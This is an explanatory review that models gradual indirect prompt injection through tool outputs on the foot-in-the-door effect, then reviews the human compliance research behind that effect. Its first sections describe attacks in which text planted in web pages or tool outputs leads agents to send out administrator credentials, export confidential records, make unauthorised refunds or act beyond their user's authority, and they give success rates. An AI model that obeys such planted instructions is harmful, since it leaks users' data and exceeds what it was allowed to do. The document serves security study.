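# The foot-in-the-door effect as a model for gradual prompt injection through tool outputs

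## What is the foot-in-the-door effect, and how does outside text reach a language model?

The foot-in-the-door effect is a finding from social psychology that people agree to a large request more often if they are asked a smaller one first. Suppose a volunteer asks households on one street to sign a petition for an animal shelter, then returns two weeks later to ask for a donation. On a similar street, the volunteer asks only for the donation. If 45 of 100 households give on the first street and 30 of 100 on the second, the earlier request raised agreement by 15 percentage points.

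The petition is the first request and the donation is the target request. The street that gets only the donation request is the control condition, which shows how many people would have given anyway. Households that refused to sign the petition should also be counted. People who sign petitions may be more generous than people who don't, so leaving out the refusers could make the petition look more effective than it was. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments of this kind in 1966. Security researchers have since used the idea to explain why an AI agent might be more likely to follow a harmful instruction in a web page when something harmless comes before it.

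### From a web page into the context window

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the foot-in-the-door effect in agents with an example in which a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a WordPress website. The model first writes a thought, which is short reasoning about what the task needs, and then an action, which names a tool and its inputs. Here the action opens an issue page on GitHub, where software projects collect public bug reports. The surrounding program fetches the page and passes its text to the model as an observation, and the model writes its next thought. Developers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

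Outsiders can usually write on a public issue page. In the example, an attacker has added two requests to the page, one to solve a trivial arithmetic problem and one for the site's administrator credentials. The model's next thought includes both requests, so the agent solves the problem and then sends the credentials to the attacker. The user typed neither request and may never look at the page.

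The page can have this influence because of what the model receives at each step. *AttriGuard* (2026) writes the agent's context at step t as

Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's earlier actions (with any reasoning it wrote) and the O's are the observations that came back. The model reads all of this before it chooses the next action. The new observation then joins the list, and the loop stops when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it. A sentence from the issue page therefore stays in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can draw on, next to the user's own request.

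The program labels each piece of text with a role. The developer's standing instructions carry one label, the user's messages a second, the model's earlier replies a third, and tool outputs (whatever a search, web page, file, email or other program returns) a fourth. The labels help, but they can't guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in a tool output. The program joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and the labels are tokens in that same sequence. Developers train models to give the developer's instructions and the user's messages priority over tool outputs, but this learned tendency can fail because the model has no separate channel for commands. Developers also can't stop tool outputs from affecting the agent altogether, because a bug report that had no influence on the agent wouldn't help it fix the bug.

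*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes web agents the same way. The user's instruction and the page text are interleaved in the agent's history, and the agent cannot reliably treat one as instruction and the other as data. Source confusion occurs when a model treats text from a tool as if it came from the user, the developer or the model itself.

Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants an instruction in material that a model will read while working for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, and Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, credit them with first demonstrating that instructions hidden in web pages or tool outputs could steer an application away from what its user wanted. Attackers have gained more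 places to hide such text since then. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, list six, including an agent's stored memory, the descriptions of its tools and the files in its workspace. The attacker they consider cannot tamper with the model or its permissions, and instead relies on the agent to do the damage with the access it already has.

### How researchers count a successful attack

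The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model carries out the planted instruction. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counts a trial as a success only if the attacker's target, such as an email address or a file path, appears in the inputs of a real tool call, so writing about sending a file does not count.

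Other measurement choices change the reported attack success rate considerably. Nakash and colleagues exclude invalid runs, such as those in which the agent calls a tool that does not exist. If 40 of 100 trials succeed and 20 are invalid, excluding the invalid runs raises the rate from 40% to 50%. They report that the share of valid runs stayed stable across their conditions, which makes comparisons between conditions more reliable than the absolute figures. Allowing repeated attempts also raises the rate. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent on 24 long browsing tasks and succeeded on 66.67% of them with one attempt each, but on 91.67% when they counted tasks with at least one success in three attempts.

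A low success rate can also come from an agent that never reached the instruction. Rashidi put the harmful instruction into one of the first five tool outputs and ran 20 scenarios at each position on GPT-4o-mini. Success fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second and 0% at the fourth and fifth. At the second position, the agent finished its task before reaching the instruction in 13 of the 20 runs. It obeyed in four of the seven runs in which it did reach the instruction, compared with 12 of 18 at the first position. With so few runs, those two proportions are hard to tell apart, so the drop between the first two positions may not reflect growing resistance.

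The control condition for testing the foot-in-the-door effect is a run with the harmful instruction alone. Many papers also report a clean run with no attack. This shows that the scoring does not produce false alarms, but it cannot show what a lead-in adds.

### Four arrangements that pass for gradual

A harmless lead-in is any innocuous material that comes before a harmful instruction. Researchers have built at least four kinds of attack that use one, and not all of them are gradual. The attacks differ in what the agent has already done when the harmful instruction arrives.

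In the paired arrangement, a single tool output contains a harmless instruction and a harmful one. The standard example is an issue page where the harmless instruction involves a sum and the harmful one involves credentials.

A topic shift is a single text that moves in steps from the page's own subject to the harmful instruction. Liu and colleagues compared against TopicAttack, a 2025 method of this kind, in the *WebTrap* experiments. They had a language model write a fake five-turn conversation that leads from the page's subject to the instruction. Such a conversation can include forged agreement, which is text an attacker writes to look like the target model's earlier replies. The agent itself does nothing during the shift.

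Rashidi's runs are examples of a late instruction, where the agent reads several clean tool outputs and then one containing a harmful instruction. *Trust No Tool* (2026) examines a similar case, in which a malicious tool behaves plausibly through several exploratory calls and causes harm only at the final action.

With escalating instructions, several tool outputs in a row each ask the agent for something, and the requests grow more serious.

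Only the last of these is escalation in the full sense, because the agent has to comply with something small before it meets something worse. The paired arrangement is still the closest to the classic two-request experiment, because it has one first request, one target request and an obvious control, which is the same page without the harmless instruction. The match is loose because the households on the first street had signed before anyone mentioned money, whereas the agent reads both instructions together and may have planned the harmful action before it carries out the harmless one. A topic shift or a late instruction need not involve any first request, so if either makes a model more compliant, having granted a small request cannot be the reason.

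### Tests of escalating instructions in tool outputs

Escalation is a familiar attack in chat, where the attacker is the user. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites average success rates of 84 to 94% for conversations that move gradually from innocuous to harmful requests. *TACT-Bench* (2026) applies the method to agents with tools, using a sequence of six escalating requests by default, but the requests still come from the user. Almost all the evidence on tool outputs dates from 2026, and no experiment on them so far seems to raise the seriousness of the requests in small steps while holding everything else fixed, though three come close.

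In the closest study, Xu and colleagues built 56 simulated office systems and gave coding agents ordinary tasks in them, such as reconciling invoices. While looking for help, the agent finds a website that the attacker controls. The site offers steps of real help on successive pages, and the agent can check that each one works. The next page contains an instruction to do something the user's task never requires, such as exporting confidential records, and presents it as a further step. The researchers varied the number of helpful steps from none to five and repeated the comparison with harmful pages built by two older methods, EIA (which fits the instruction to the page around it) and EVA (which refines the instruction through trial and error).

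| Harmful page | Agent | Success with no earlier help | Success with five helpful steps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' own | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 85.7% | 60.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' own | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5% | 67.9% | 30.4 |
| EIA | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 32.1% | 8.9 |
| EIA | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.0% | 55.4% | 30.4 |
| EVA | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 32.1% | 17.8 |
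| EVA | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.0% | 51.8% | 26.8 |

All six comparisons point in the same direction, and the runs without help are a proper control. This is good evidence that carrying out a site's harmless steps makes an agent more likely to carry out its harmful one. It is weaker evidence about escalation, because the five helpful steps are all harmless and the seriousness increases only once, at the final request. The design therefore resembles a two-request experiment with five first requests instead of one. The harmful request may also fit the work better once the agent has followed the site's procedure that far.

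The wording of the last page matters at least as much as the help. When the researchers kept the helpful steps but removed the page's appeal to an official policy, success on Codex dropped to 12.5%, lower than with the complete page and no prior help. On ZCode, the same change resulted in 41.0% success, slightly higher than with the complete page and no prior help. So on Codex, at least, the helpful steps seem to make a persuasive page more effective but do little without one. Xu and colleagues call the result trust-like behaviour and do not claim that the agents trust anything as people do.

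The *WebTrap* attack is closer to a true step-by-step escalation. Liu and colleagues planted three texts on three pages: a navigation hint with no sign of the attacker's aim, a text presenting that aim as a precondition of the user's task, and the command itself. Removing the first text cut the success rate in single attempts from 66.67% to 33.33%, or from 16 of the 24 tasks to 8. But the first text also sends the agent to the page with the second, so the drop could reflect a change in what the agent reads or in how willing it is. The detailed scores are more consistent with the first explanation. With all three texts in place, 23 agents began to pursue the attacker's goal and 16 finished; without the hint, 8 began and 8 finished. The hint appears to have mattered for leading agents to the later texts, and there is no sign that it made them more willing to carry out the harmful act.

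*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single injected message with an attack spread over up to five turns, in which harmless-looking intermediate actions connect the user's task to the attacker's. The success rate rose from 2.08% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o. It barely changed on Gemini-3 (41.0% to 43.1%) and stayed at 0% on Claude-4.5. But the spread-out attack also used different text and rewrote it in response to the agent's actions, while the single message was a stock one, so the gain could come from the extra turns, the different text or the rewriting.

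*Blocking at the Boundary*, by Liu and colleagues, presents a larger collection of multi-step attacks, with 479 confirmed cases on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It includes only runs in which the attack reached its goal, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Each attack must have at least two causally linked stages that each advance it, which excludes a single instruction split into pieces. A staged attack need not escalate from a small request to a large one. In one case with no small request first, an agent handling refunds read a false note that an earlier refund had never arrived, checked the order against genuine records, and three steps later paid out another $3,612.59.

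*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether citing an earlier agreement makes an agent more likely to go along with a larger request. One agent agreed to a limited piece of work, then received a request from another agent that went beyond what its user had authorised. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of runs in which the first agent attempted the unauthorised action rose from 43.3% to 96.7% when the second agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason to comply. Both groups had made the same agreement and faced the same larger request, so the difference measures the effect of the appeal to consistency. The experiment does not show whether the agreement would have had any effect if nobody had mentioned it.

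## How strong is the effect in people, and when does it fail or reverse?

Freedman and Fraser ran both of their 1966 experiments in Palo Alto, California. For the first, they picked 156 housewives at random from the telephone directory. A caller from a consumers' group asked some of the women to answer a few questions about household soaps, then questioned those who agreed. He made the same request to others, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would call back if he needed them. He told a third set of women about the organisation and its survey but asked for nothing.

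Three days later, the researchers called all of these women again and called a control group for the first time. They made the large target request, asking each woman to let five or six men into her house for two hours to count and classify her household products.

| Earlier call | Agreed to the inventory |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer it, but got no questions | 33.3% |
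| Heard about the organisation | 27.8% |
| None (control condition) | 22.2% |

Answering the survey raised agreement to the later request by 30.6 percentage points. Hearing about the organisation raised it by only 5.6, so familiarity with the caller can't account for most of the gain. Women who agreed to a survey that never took place accepted the later request 19.5 points less often than women who had answered the questions, but this result is harder to interpret. With fewer than 40 women in each group, the gap amounts to about seven people, and one that size would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

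### What happens to the people who refuse the first request

Freedman and Fraser calculated the 52.8% agreement rate from everyone they approached, including the women who refused the survey. According to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a textbook publisher's close reading of the 1966 paper, only about two thirds of the women agreed to answer questions about soap, and none of those who refused later agreed to the inventory. Among the women who agreed to the survey, the rate was therefore about 79%.

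This 79% isn't directly comparable with the control group's 22.2%, because the control group included women who would have turned down the survey. If those women would also have refused the inventory, all the agreement in the control group came from the more cooperative two thirds, about 33% of whom agreed. On that assumption, the survey raised agreement by around 46 points among the women who took part in it, and by 31 points across everyone the caller tried. The lower number better measures what the tactic achieves, since a caller can't tell in advance who will refuse.

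In the second and more famous experiment, researchers visited homes and asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know which request a household had received, asked the residents to accept a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. In the control group, 16.7% agreed (4 of 24). Among residents who had first been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed (19 of 25). In each of the other three groups, 47 to 48% agreed, so even a request to sign a petition about California's beauty raised agreement by about 31 percentage points.

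Freedman and Fraser again counted everyone, but they didn't report how many had granted the small request, only that the four groups differed little. Macmillan Learning found no support in the paper for the common statement that nearly everyone did. Without that number, we can't work out the effect on those who complied, as we can for the survey. The researchers also assigned requests to whole blocks rather than single homes, so some of the difference between groups could reflect differences between neighbourhoods. That could matter a good deal with about two dozen homes in each group.

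### The average effect across later experiments

Later experiments have mostly found something much smaller. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put the average effect at a correlation, r, of about .09 to .17. An r of 0 would mean that the first request made no difference to the target request. An r of 1 would mean that everyone agreed after a first request and nobody agreed without one. When the two groups are the same size, r follows from the compliance rates:

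r = (p₁ − p₀) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))

Here p₁ is the share who agree after a first request, p₀ is the share who agree in the control condition, and p̄ is the average of the two.

Suppose 30% of people would give to a charity if asked without an earlier request. After a small first request, about 46.5% would give if r is .17, and about 38.5% would if r is .09. In the invented example of the animal shelter, agreement rose from 30% to 45%, which is an r of about .15, near the top of that range. By the same formula, r is about .32 for the survey experiment and about .59 for the matching road signs.

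The average effect is still useful to someone who makes many requests. A charity that knocks on 1,000 doors would gain about 85 donors even at the lower figure, though the extra visits would offset some of that benefit. But the effect gives little reason to expect that a particular person who grants a small favour will go on to grant a large one. At an r of .09, more than 60 of every 100 people in the example still refuse the large request.

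### Repeating the original experiment

Gamian-Wilk and Doliński repeated the household inventory experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. As they reported in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020), the first request raised compliance in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and it had no significant effect in either country in 2013. People also became less willing to comply over the decade. Gamian-Wilk and Doliński add that nobody has since found an effect as large as in the original studies.

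This is a serious failure in the most direct test of the original finding, but it doesn't show that the effect has disappeared. The household inventory may have become a poor request for testing it. Macmillan Learning asks what woman today would let five or six strange men into her home on the strength of a phone call. If hardly anyone will agree under any conditions, a first request can't raise the agreement rate much. For example, if 5% of the control group agreed, an effect of r = .10 would raise the rate to only about 10%. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

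Gamian-Wilk and Doliński attribute their results to the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning that it closely resembles real life. If people become warier of strangers who phone them, the experiment's results will presumably reflect that. On this reading, the size of the effect depends on the request, the place and the decade, so it would be unwise to apply a figure from 1966 to any other setting.

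### When the same person asks again at once

In some conditions, a small first request makes people less willing to grant the next one. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person or someone new made it. People agreed less often than the control group when the same person asked again immediately, and more often in the other three combinations.

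Chartrand and colleagues made the target request to people who had already granted the small one. Such people are probably more agreeable than average, which should have favoured the foot-in-the-door effect. The reversal they found is more striking for that reason.

Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) also studied a reverse effect in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*. They connected it with how strongly a person prefers to be consistent, which earlier researchers had linked to a larger foot-in-the-door effect. They also noted that other work had found resistance when requests came too close together. The same sequence of requests may therefore push different people in opposite directions, which would help explain why the average effects are small.

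Still, a quick second request from the same person can work. Guéguen and Fischer-Lokou (1999) stopped people in the street and asked them for the time before asking for money. Of these people, 43% agreed to give money, compared with 28% of those asked for it directly. Meta-analyses from the 1980s also found that the delay between requests made little difference on average, and that the tactic worked whether one person or two made the requests. These averages don't rule out what Chartrand and colleagues found, because examining each factor separately could hide a problem that arises only when the same person asks again without delay. But the street experiment had both features and found the usual effect.

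The conflict matters for prompt injection because the paired arrangement, with both instructions in one tool output, has the same two features. If the human findings carried over directly, including the harmless instruction might make the attack less likely to succeed.

### Requests to do something harmful

Most foot-in-the-door experiments end by asking people to do something worthwhile, such as make a donation or support a road-safety campaign, but attackers want an agent to do something it shouldn't. This is the largest gap between the human evidence and how security researchers use it.

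Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon concluded from their 1984 meta-analysis that the effect requires a prosocial request, one that serves other people or a good cause. Some later psychologists hold that the tactic also helps with commercial requests. Freedman and Fraser's inventory, which a consumers' group wanted for its research, is a borderline case. Neither view covers requests to do harm.

In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) asked the wider question of whether doing something good or bad changes what people do next. Their first meta-analysis covered 217 results from 31,242 participants in experiments where the initial act was good. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

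In the 37 results from foot-in-the-door experiments with prosocial requests, people who had helped once were more likely to help again (g = 0.44, or an r of about .21). An effect of that size is enough to raise agreement from 30% to about 50%. In other kinds of experiment, where people had, for example, imagined volunteering or written about their own good qualities before getting a chance to do something else good, the average effect was practically zero (g = 0.03). So the evidence for consistency comes from requests for help that grow larger, and it doesn't extend to good behaviour in general.

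The figure of 0.44 may be too high. The foot-in-the-door experiments were small, with about 90 participants on average, and Ferguson and colleagues had no unpublished ones to compare them with. One of their two statistical checks suggested that some weak results were never published, although correcting for this barely changed the estimate. They also included only experiments in which both acts took place in one session, to keep other events from interfering. This excludes both of Freedman and Fraser's experiments, which had gaps of three days and two weeks. It also means that the tactic works on average within a single session, even though it backfired in one of Chartrand and colleagues' conditions.

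By contrast, in experiments where the second act was bad, such as cheating, people who had first done, remembered or imagined something good behaved worse than the control group, with a g of 0.25. Psychologists call this moral licensing, since people seem to treat the good deed as permission for a bad one. Such an effect would help an attacker, because a harmless action would make a harmful one more likely, but it is doubtful that the effect exists. Ferguson and colleagues found signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished, and both of their corrections brought the estimate close to zero. Also, none of the 67 results came from a foot-in-the-door experiment, so they can't show whether granting a small favour makes someone more willing to grant a harmful one.

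The second meta-analysis covered 132 results from 14,443 participants who began with a bad act. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for people to go on to further bad acts under any of the conditions they examined. The only reliable effect was that people did more good afterwards, as if to make up for what they had done (g = 0.27). This is good evidence against a general tendency to go from bad to worse within a session. It is weaker evidence about someone who actually agrees to a small wrong and then faces a slightly larger one, because, as in the first meta-analysis, the initial act could be one that participants only recalled or imagined.

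Two field experiments in France came closer to that situation, and their results were mixed. In Bordeaux in 2005, a man asked passers-by to answer a short opinion poll and then to hold his stepladder while he unscrewed a road sign to take home. Among 74 people, the poll made no significant difference overall. It seemed to make men more willing to help with the theft (70.6%, compared with 37.5% in the control condition) and women less willing (14.3%, compared with 55%). In a bookshop in 2001, a 12-year-old boy asked adults to reach for a magazine that he was too young to buy, and then to buy it for him. Of those who received both requests, 21.3% agreed to buy it, compared with 6.3% of those who received only the second. The increase was significant for men (from 10% to 32.5%) but not for women (from 2.5% to 10%).

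The bookshop result is a counterexample to the idea that the effect is limited to good causes. The experiment had 160 participants, more than many foot-in-the-door experiments, and everyone granted the first request, so it doesn't matter how refusals of that request are counted. The difference between men and women deserves less weight, because the researchers hadn't expected it and the Bordeaux experiment had only 16 to 21 people in each subgroup. The researchers also pointed out that both target requests, though wrong, were still favours to someone who needed help. Perhaps people will agree to a harmful act as long as it still looks like helping. Two small experiments can't settle that, but it is a narrower limit than the one Dillard and colleagues proposed.

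### Milgram's graded shocks

The best-known case of people moving in small steps towards harm comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in Connecticut in the 1960s. Volunteers believed they were helping with research on learning and memory by giving another person an electric shock for each wrong answer. The supposed shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. In one version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level, two steps beyond the button marked as a danger of severe shock (Smith, 2017, *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*).

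Stephen Gilbert suggested in 1981 that the small steps between shocks might explain why so many of Milgram's participants went on. Someone who has just given 15 volts has little reason to refuse 30, and the next increase is just as small. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński call this a "multiple foot-in-the-door", but point out that experiments had not yet shown that it was why the participants obeyed.

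Milgram's finding that 26 of 40 people gave the strongest shock can't show whether the gradual increase made them more likely to obey, because all 40 went through the same series of steps. A test would need a control group that is asked to give a strong shock straight away. If just as many people in that group obeyed, the gradual increase would have added nothing.

A more recent version has the same limitation. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, by Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, used a shortened form of the procedure in Poland, because ethical rules no longer allow a full repeat. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 90% of the 80 participants, aged 18 to 69, pressed the last of ten buttons. The difference from Milgram's 65% doesn't mean that people have become more obedient, because his participants had 30 levels to get through, which gave them many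 more chances to stop, and at much higher voltages.

The experimenter was another strong influence. He told participants to continue, and they had to refuse him to his face. Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, propose that participants are torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to damage their relationship with the experimenter. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that people were more obedient when the authority was physically close. If that is right, the steps may have mattered less than the experimenter.

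In Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without pressure*, the callers had no power over the people they phoned. An attacker who plants text in a web page also has no power over the agent, and can't stand beside it while it works. But the attacker can write as though someone in authority had approved the request. Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded much less often once they removed its appeal to an official policy.

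## Why does a small request change what people do next?

Freedman and Fraser's callers put no pressure on the people they phoned and offered them nothing in return. The most common explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is that the first request works for this reason. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who grants a small favour may come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". The psychologist Daryl Bem developed the idea in 1967 and 1972 as self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and then act on those attitudes.

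Doliński (2009) sets out the steps in *People in a freezer*. In the animal shelter example, a woman signs the petition and then asks herself why she did. Nobody paid or threatened her, so she concludes that she must care about animals, or that she is a helpful person. Two weeks later the volunteer asks for a donation. Giving now fits the way she sees herself, so she is more likely to agree than if the volunteer had never brought the petition.

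The explanation is testable because it can fail at any of these steps. If the volunteer had paid her to sign, she could have attributed her signing to the money. If she had refused, she might have concluded that she wasn't especially helpful. Even if she had come to see herself differently, she might not have cared about acting consistently.

### Other processes at work

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the research and argued that a first request can set off five processes besides self-perception: reactance, conformity, a need for consistency, attributions and commitment. Some of these can make people less willing to agree to a later request.

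Reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom to choose. It works against the requester, because two requests in quick succession can feel like pressure. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) uses the rule of reciprocity to explain why people resist an immediate second request from the same person. Under that rule, someone who has just done a favour doesn't expect the recipient to ask for another.

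Conformity can make people more or less likely to agree to the next request. Someone who learns that most people granted the first request may see helping as normal, while someone who learns that few did may feel free to refuse.

People who feel a need for consistency should be more likely to comply. Psychologists often connect this need with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. In a standard test for dissonance, people write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers check whether their opinion has moved towards the essay's position. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* casts doubt on whether this procedure provides robust evidence for the theory. This is less of a problem for the foot-in-the-door effect than for dissonance theory, because signing a petition for a shelter doesn't usually go against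 the signer's beliefs.

Attributions are the explanations people give for behaviour, and different attributions have different effects. In three studies of support for blood donation, Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) had people wear a badge or write a slogan. This small act generally increased later support when the researchers encouraged people to think about helping others, but made no difference or reduced it when they encouraged people to think about making a good impression. Perhaps someone who wears a badge to look good has little reason to conclude that she cares about blood donation.

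Isenberg and Brauer (2022) write that completing a first act gives people a sense of commitment to the attitude behind it. People then want to stay consistent with that attitude, which makes them more likely to comply with later requests. How people commit also matters. Cialdini and Goldstein describe an experiment in which students who volunteered for an AIDS awareness project by actively marking a form were more likely to turn up than those who volunteered passively.

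Burger argues that the combined effect of these processes can explain why the tactic sometimes works, sometimes does nothing and sometimes backfires. In an invented example, 30% of people would donate without an earlier request, so the odds of agreement (the share who agree divided by the share who refuse) are 0.43. If self-perception multiplies these odds by 1.5, and resistance multiplies them by 0.6 because the same volunteer asks again at once, the odds are multiplied by 0.9 overall and agreement falls to about 28%. If a different volunteer asks a week later and meets no such resistance, agreement rises to 39%.

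Burger's account explains a confusing set of results, but it is hard to disprove. Because it includes some processes that raise compliance and others that lower it, it can fit almost any result after the fact. The more useful tests change one condition that should matter under self-perception theory, such as payment, and check whether compliance changes as predicted.

### Carrying out the first request

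If people learn about themselves from what they do, carrying out a request should have more effect than just agreeing to it. Burger compared the two using odds ratios, which divide the odds of agreement after a first request by the odds in the control condition. A ratio of 1 means the first request made no difference.

| First request | Odds ratio | Agreement if 30% would agree anyway |
|---|---|---|
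| People carried it out | 1.47 | 39% |
| People only agreed to it | 1.16 | 33% |
| More involving task | 1.58 | 40% |
| Less involving task | 1.28 | 35% |

Both comparisons fit self-perception theory, but they fit commitment equally well, since people who have put more work into a cause may feel more tied to it. Both are also comparisons between separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways, such as the cause or the delay between requests. The 1966 survey experiment made the first comparison directly and found a difference in the same direction, but it had few participants.

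People who carry out a request may also spend longer with the person who made it, and contact alone can make them more willing to help. Cialdini and Goldstein describe studies in which people complied more often after a short, trivial conversation than after a one-sided greeting. In another study, people were more likely to grant a stranger's request after spending a little time in the stranger's presence. Contact can't explain the results of Freedman and Fraser's road-sign experiment, where a different person made the second request, but it could account for part of the increase in compliance when the same person makes both requests.

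People who try to do a small favour and fail are still more likely to grant the next request, as Doliński found in experiments published in 2000. This result fits self-perception theory well, because a sincere attempt shows as much about a person's willingness to help as a successful one.

*Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* describes a field experiment that varied both the size of the first request and whether people carried it out. The results were compatible with people drawing some conclusion about themselves, but didn't support a strict version of self-perception theory.

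Ferguson and colleagues tested self-perception theory across a much wider set of experiments on moral behaviour. They expected people to behave more consistently when the first act was real instead of imagined, and when both acts belonged to the same area of life, such as protecting the environment. Each difference appeared when examined on its own, but neither remained reliable once they controlled for other differences between the experiments. This counts against self-perception as a general theory of moral behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the foot-in-the-door effect, because experiments on that effect always begin with a real act, so the comparison with imagined acts relied on other kinds of experiment.

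### Payment and refusal

Paying people for the first favour gives them another reason for having done it. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, gave some participants $1 to sign a petition about homelessness. The paid signers were less likely than the unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a canned food drive. Participants who were told they were helpful people were more likely to see themselves as altruistic and to volunteer for the food drive.

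Doliński describes a similar result from 1982, in which the first request had less effect on what people did later when the person making it had a disability. Most people feel that they ought to help in that situation, so they learn little about their own character from helping.

The theory also predicts that people who refuse the first request become less likely to grant the next one. In a telephone experiment reported in *To comply or not comply* (1975), researchers asked some people to answer eight questions, which almost anyone would do, and others to answer 50, which almost everyone would refuse. A different public service organisation then asked everyone to answer 30 questions. In the control condition, 33.3% agreed, compared with 51.9% after the small request and 21.9% after the large one.

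The fall after a refusal matches the prediction but is weak evidence on its own. Only 32 people received the 50-question request, so the drop below the control rate is about four people. The 30-point difference between the small and large requests is more convincing, though it doesn't show how much came from the small request raising agreement and how much from the large one lowering it.

A refusal can also make people more likely to agree later. In the door-in-the-face technique, a requester asks for far too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Cialdini and Goldstein report that this reliably raises agreement, probably because people feel they should answer one concession with another. It stops working when someone else makes the second request, which may be why it didn't help in the 1975 experiment. So a refusal should reduce later compliance mainly when the second request doesn't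 look like a concession from the person who was refused.

### Does a changed self-image explain the later agreement?

Evidence from payment and refusal is only indirect, because it shows what people do, not how they see themselves. Gorassini and Olson (1995), in *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, measured self-image directly in two experiments. Participants who received social approval for a small favour rated themselves as more helpful afterwards. In the second experiment, participants rated themselves as less helpful when they learned that everyone else was doing the favour too. Self-image had therefore changed, but the ratings didn't predict who would grant the large request.

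Before the experiments, women saw themselves as more helpful than men did, and this difference predicted compliance with the large request. A long-held self-image may therefore influence whether someone helps, even if a single small favour doesn't change it enough to matter.

Burger and Caldwell's results suggest that a small request sometimes makes people more likely to comply later by changing how they see themselves. Using a statistical method called mediation analysis, they found that the change in self-image could account for the change in compliance. This is the best direct evidence for the self-perception explanation, but mediation analysis can't rule out some other change that affected both participants' ratings of themselves and their decision to help. Doliński adds that participants rated their own altruism just after the first request, and that the questionnaire may have prompted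 them to think about themselves in a way they otherwise wouldn't have. He points out that researchers have never found the change when they waited until later, such as the next day, to measure it.

Researchers also disagree about what people conclude about themselves. Gorassini and Olson's participants came to see themselves as more helpful but no more submissive, whereas those in Doliński's 2000 study came to see themselves as more submissive but no more altruistic. In Burger and Caldwell's study, later compliance was associated with only one part of the helpfulness scale, which measured support for others. The studies used different measures, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the disagreement is still awkward for the view that self-perception is the main cause.

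Cialdini and Goldstein offer a possible reason for Gorassini and Olson's result. The same experimenter made both requests within a short time, so the reciprocity rule may have cancelled out the effect of a better self-image. That is plausible, but it also shows how a theory with several opposing processes can be made to fit a result it failed to predict.

Another possibility is that self-perception affects only people who want to be consistent. Guadagno and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, with 102 students, a strong preference for consistency overcame the resistance people feel when requests come too close together, as long as the researchers reminded them of their earlier help. In the second, with 178 students, the same reminder made those with a weak preference for consistency less likely to grant the larger request. Guadagno and colleagues suggest that such people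 may have a stronger desire to act inconsistently with their earlier behavior when reminded of it.

Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found a similar split. They asked some students to sign a letter urging the president to help the homeless, and phoned a few days later about a food drive. Signing the letter made students with a clear self-concept more likely to help with the food drive, and made students with an unclear one less likely to help. A second study with different requests had the same result.

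### The requests that come in between

Doliński's main objection concerns the delay between the two requests, which averaged 4.4 days in later studies. If granting one small request changes how people see themselves, refusing another should change it back. The theory therefore seems to assume that nobody asks participants for anything else during the delay.

To find out how often people receive requests, Doliński asked 12 women studying at a Warsaw university to keep a diary for four days. They recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. Another 12 students, half of them men, sent a text message each time someone asked them for something. They averaged 11.8 requests a day over three days and granted 62%. At those rates, someone waiting three days for the second request would refuse roughly 7 to 13 other requests. People in the control condition would also grant many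 requests, which should make them see themselves as helpful too.

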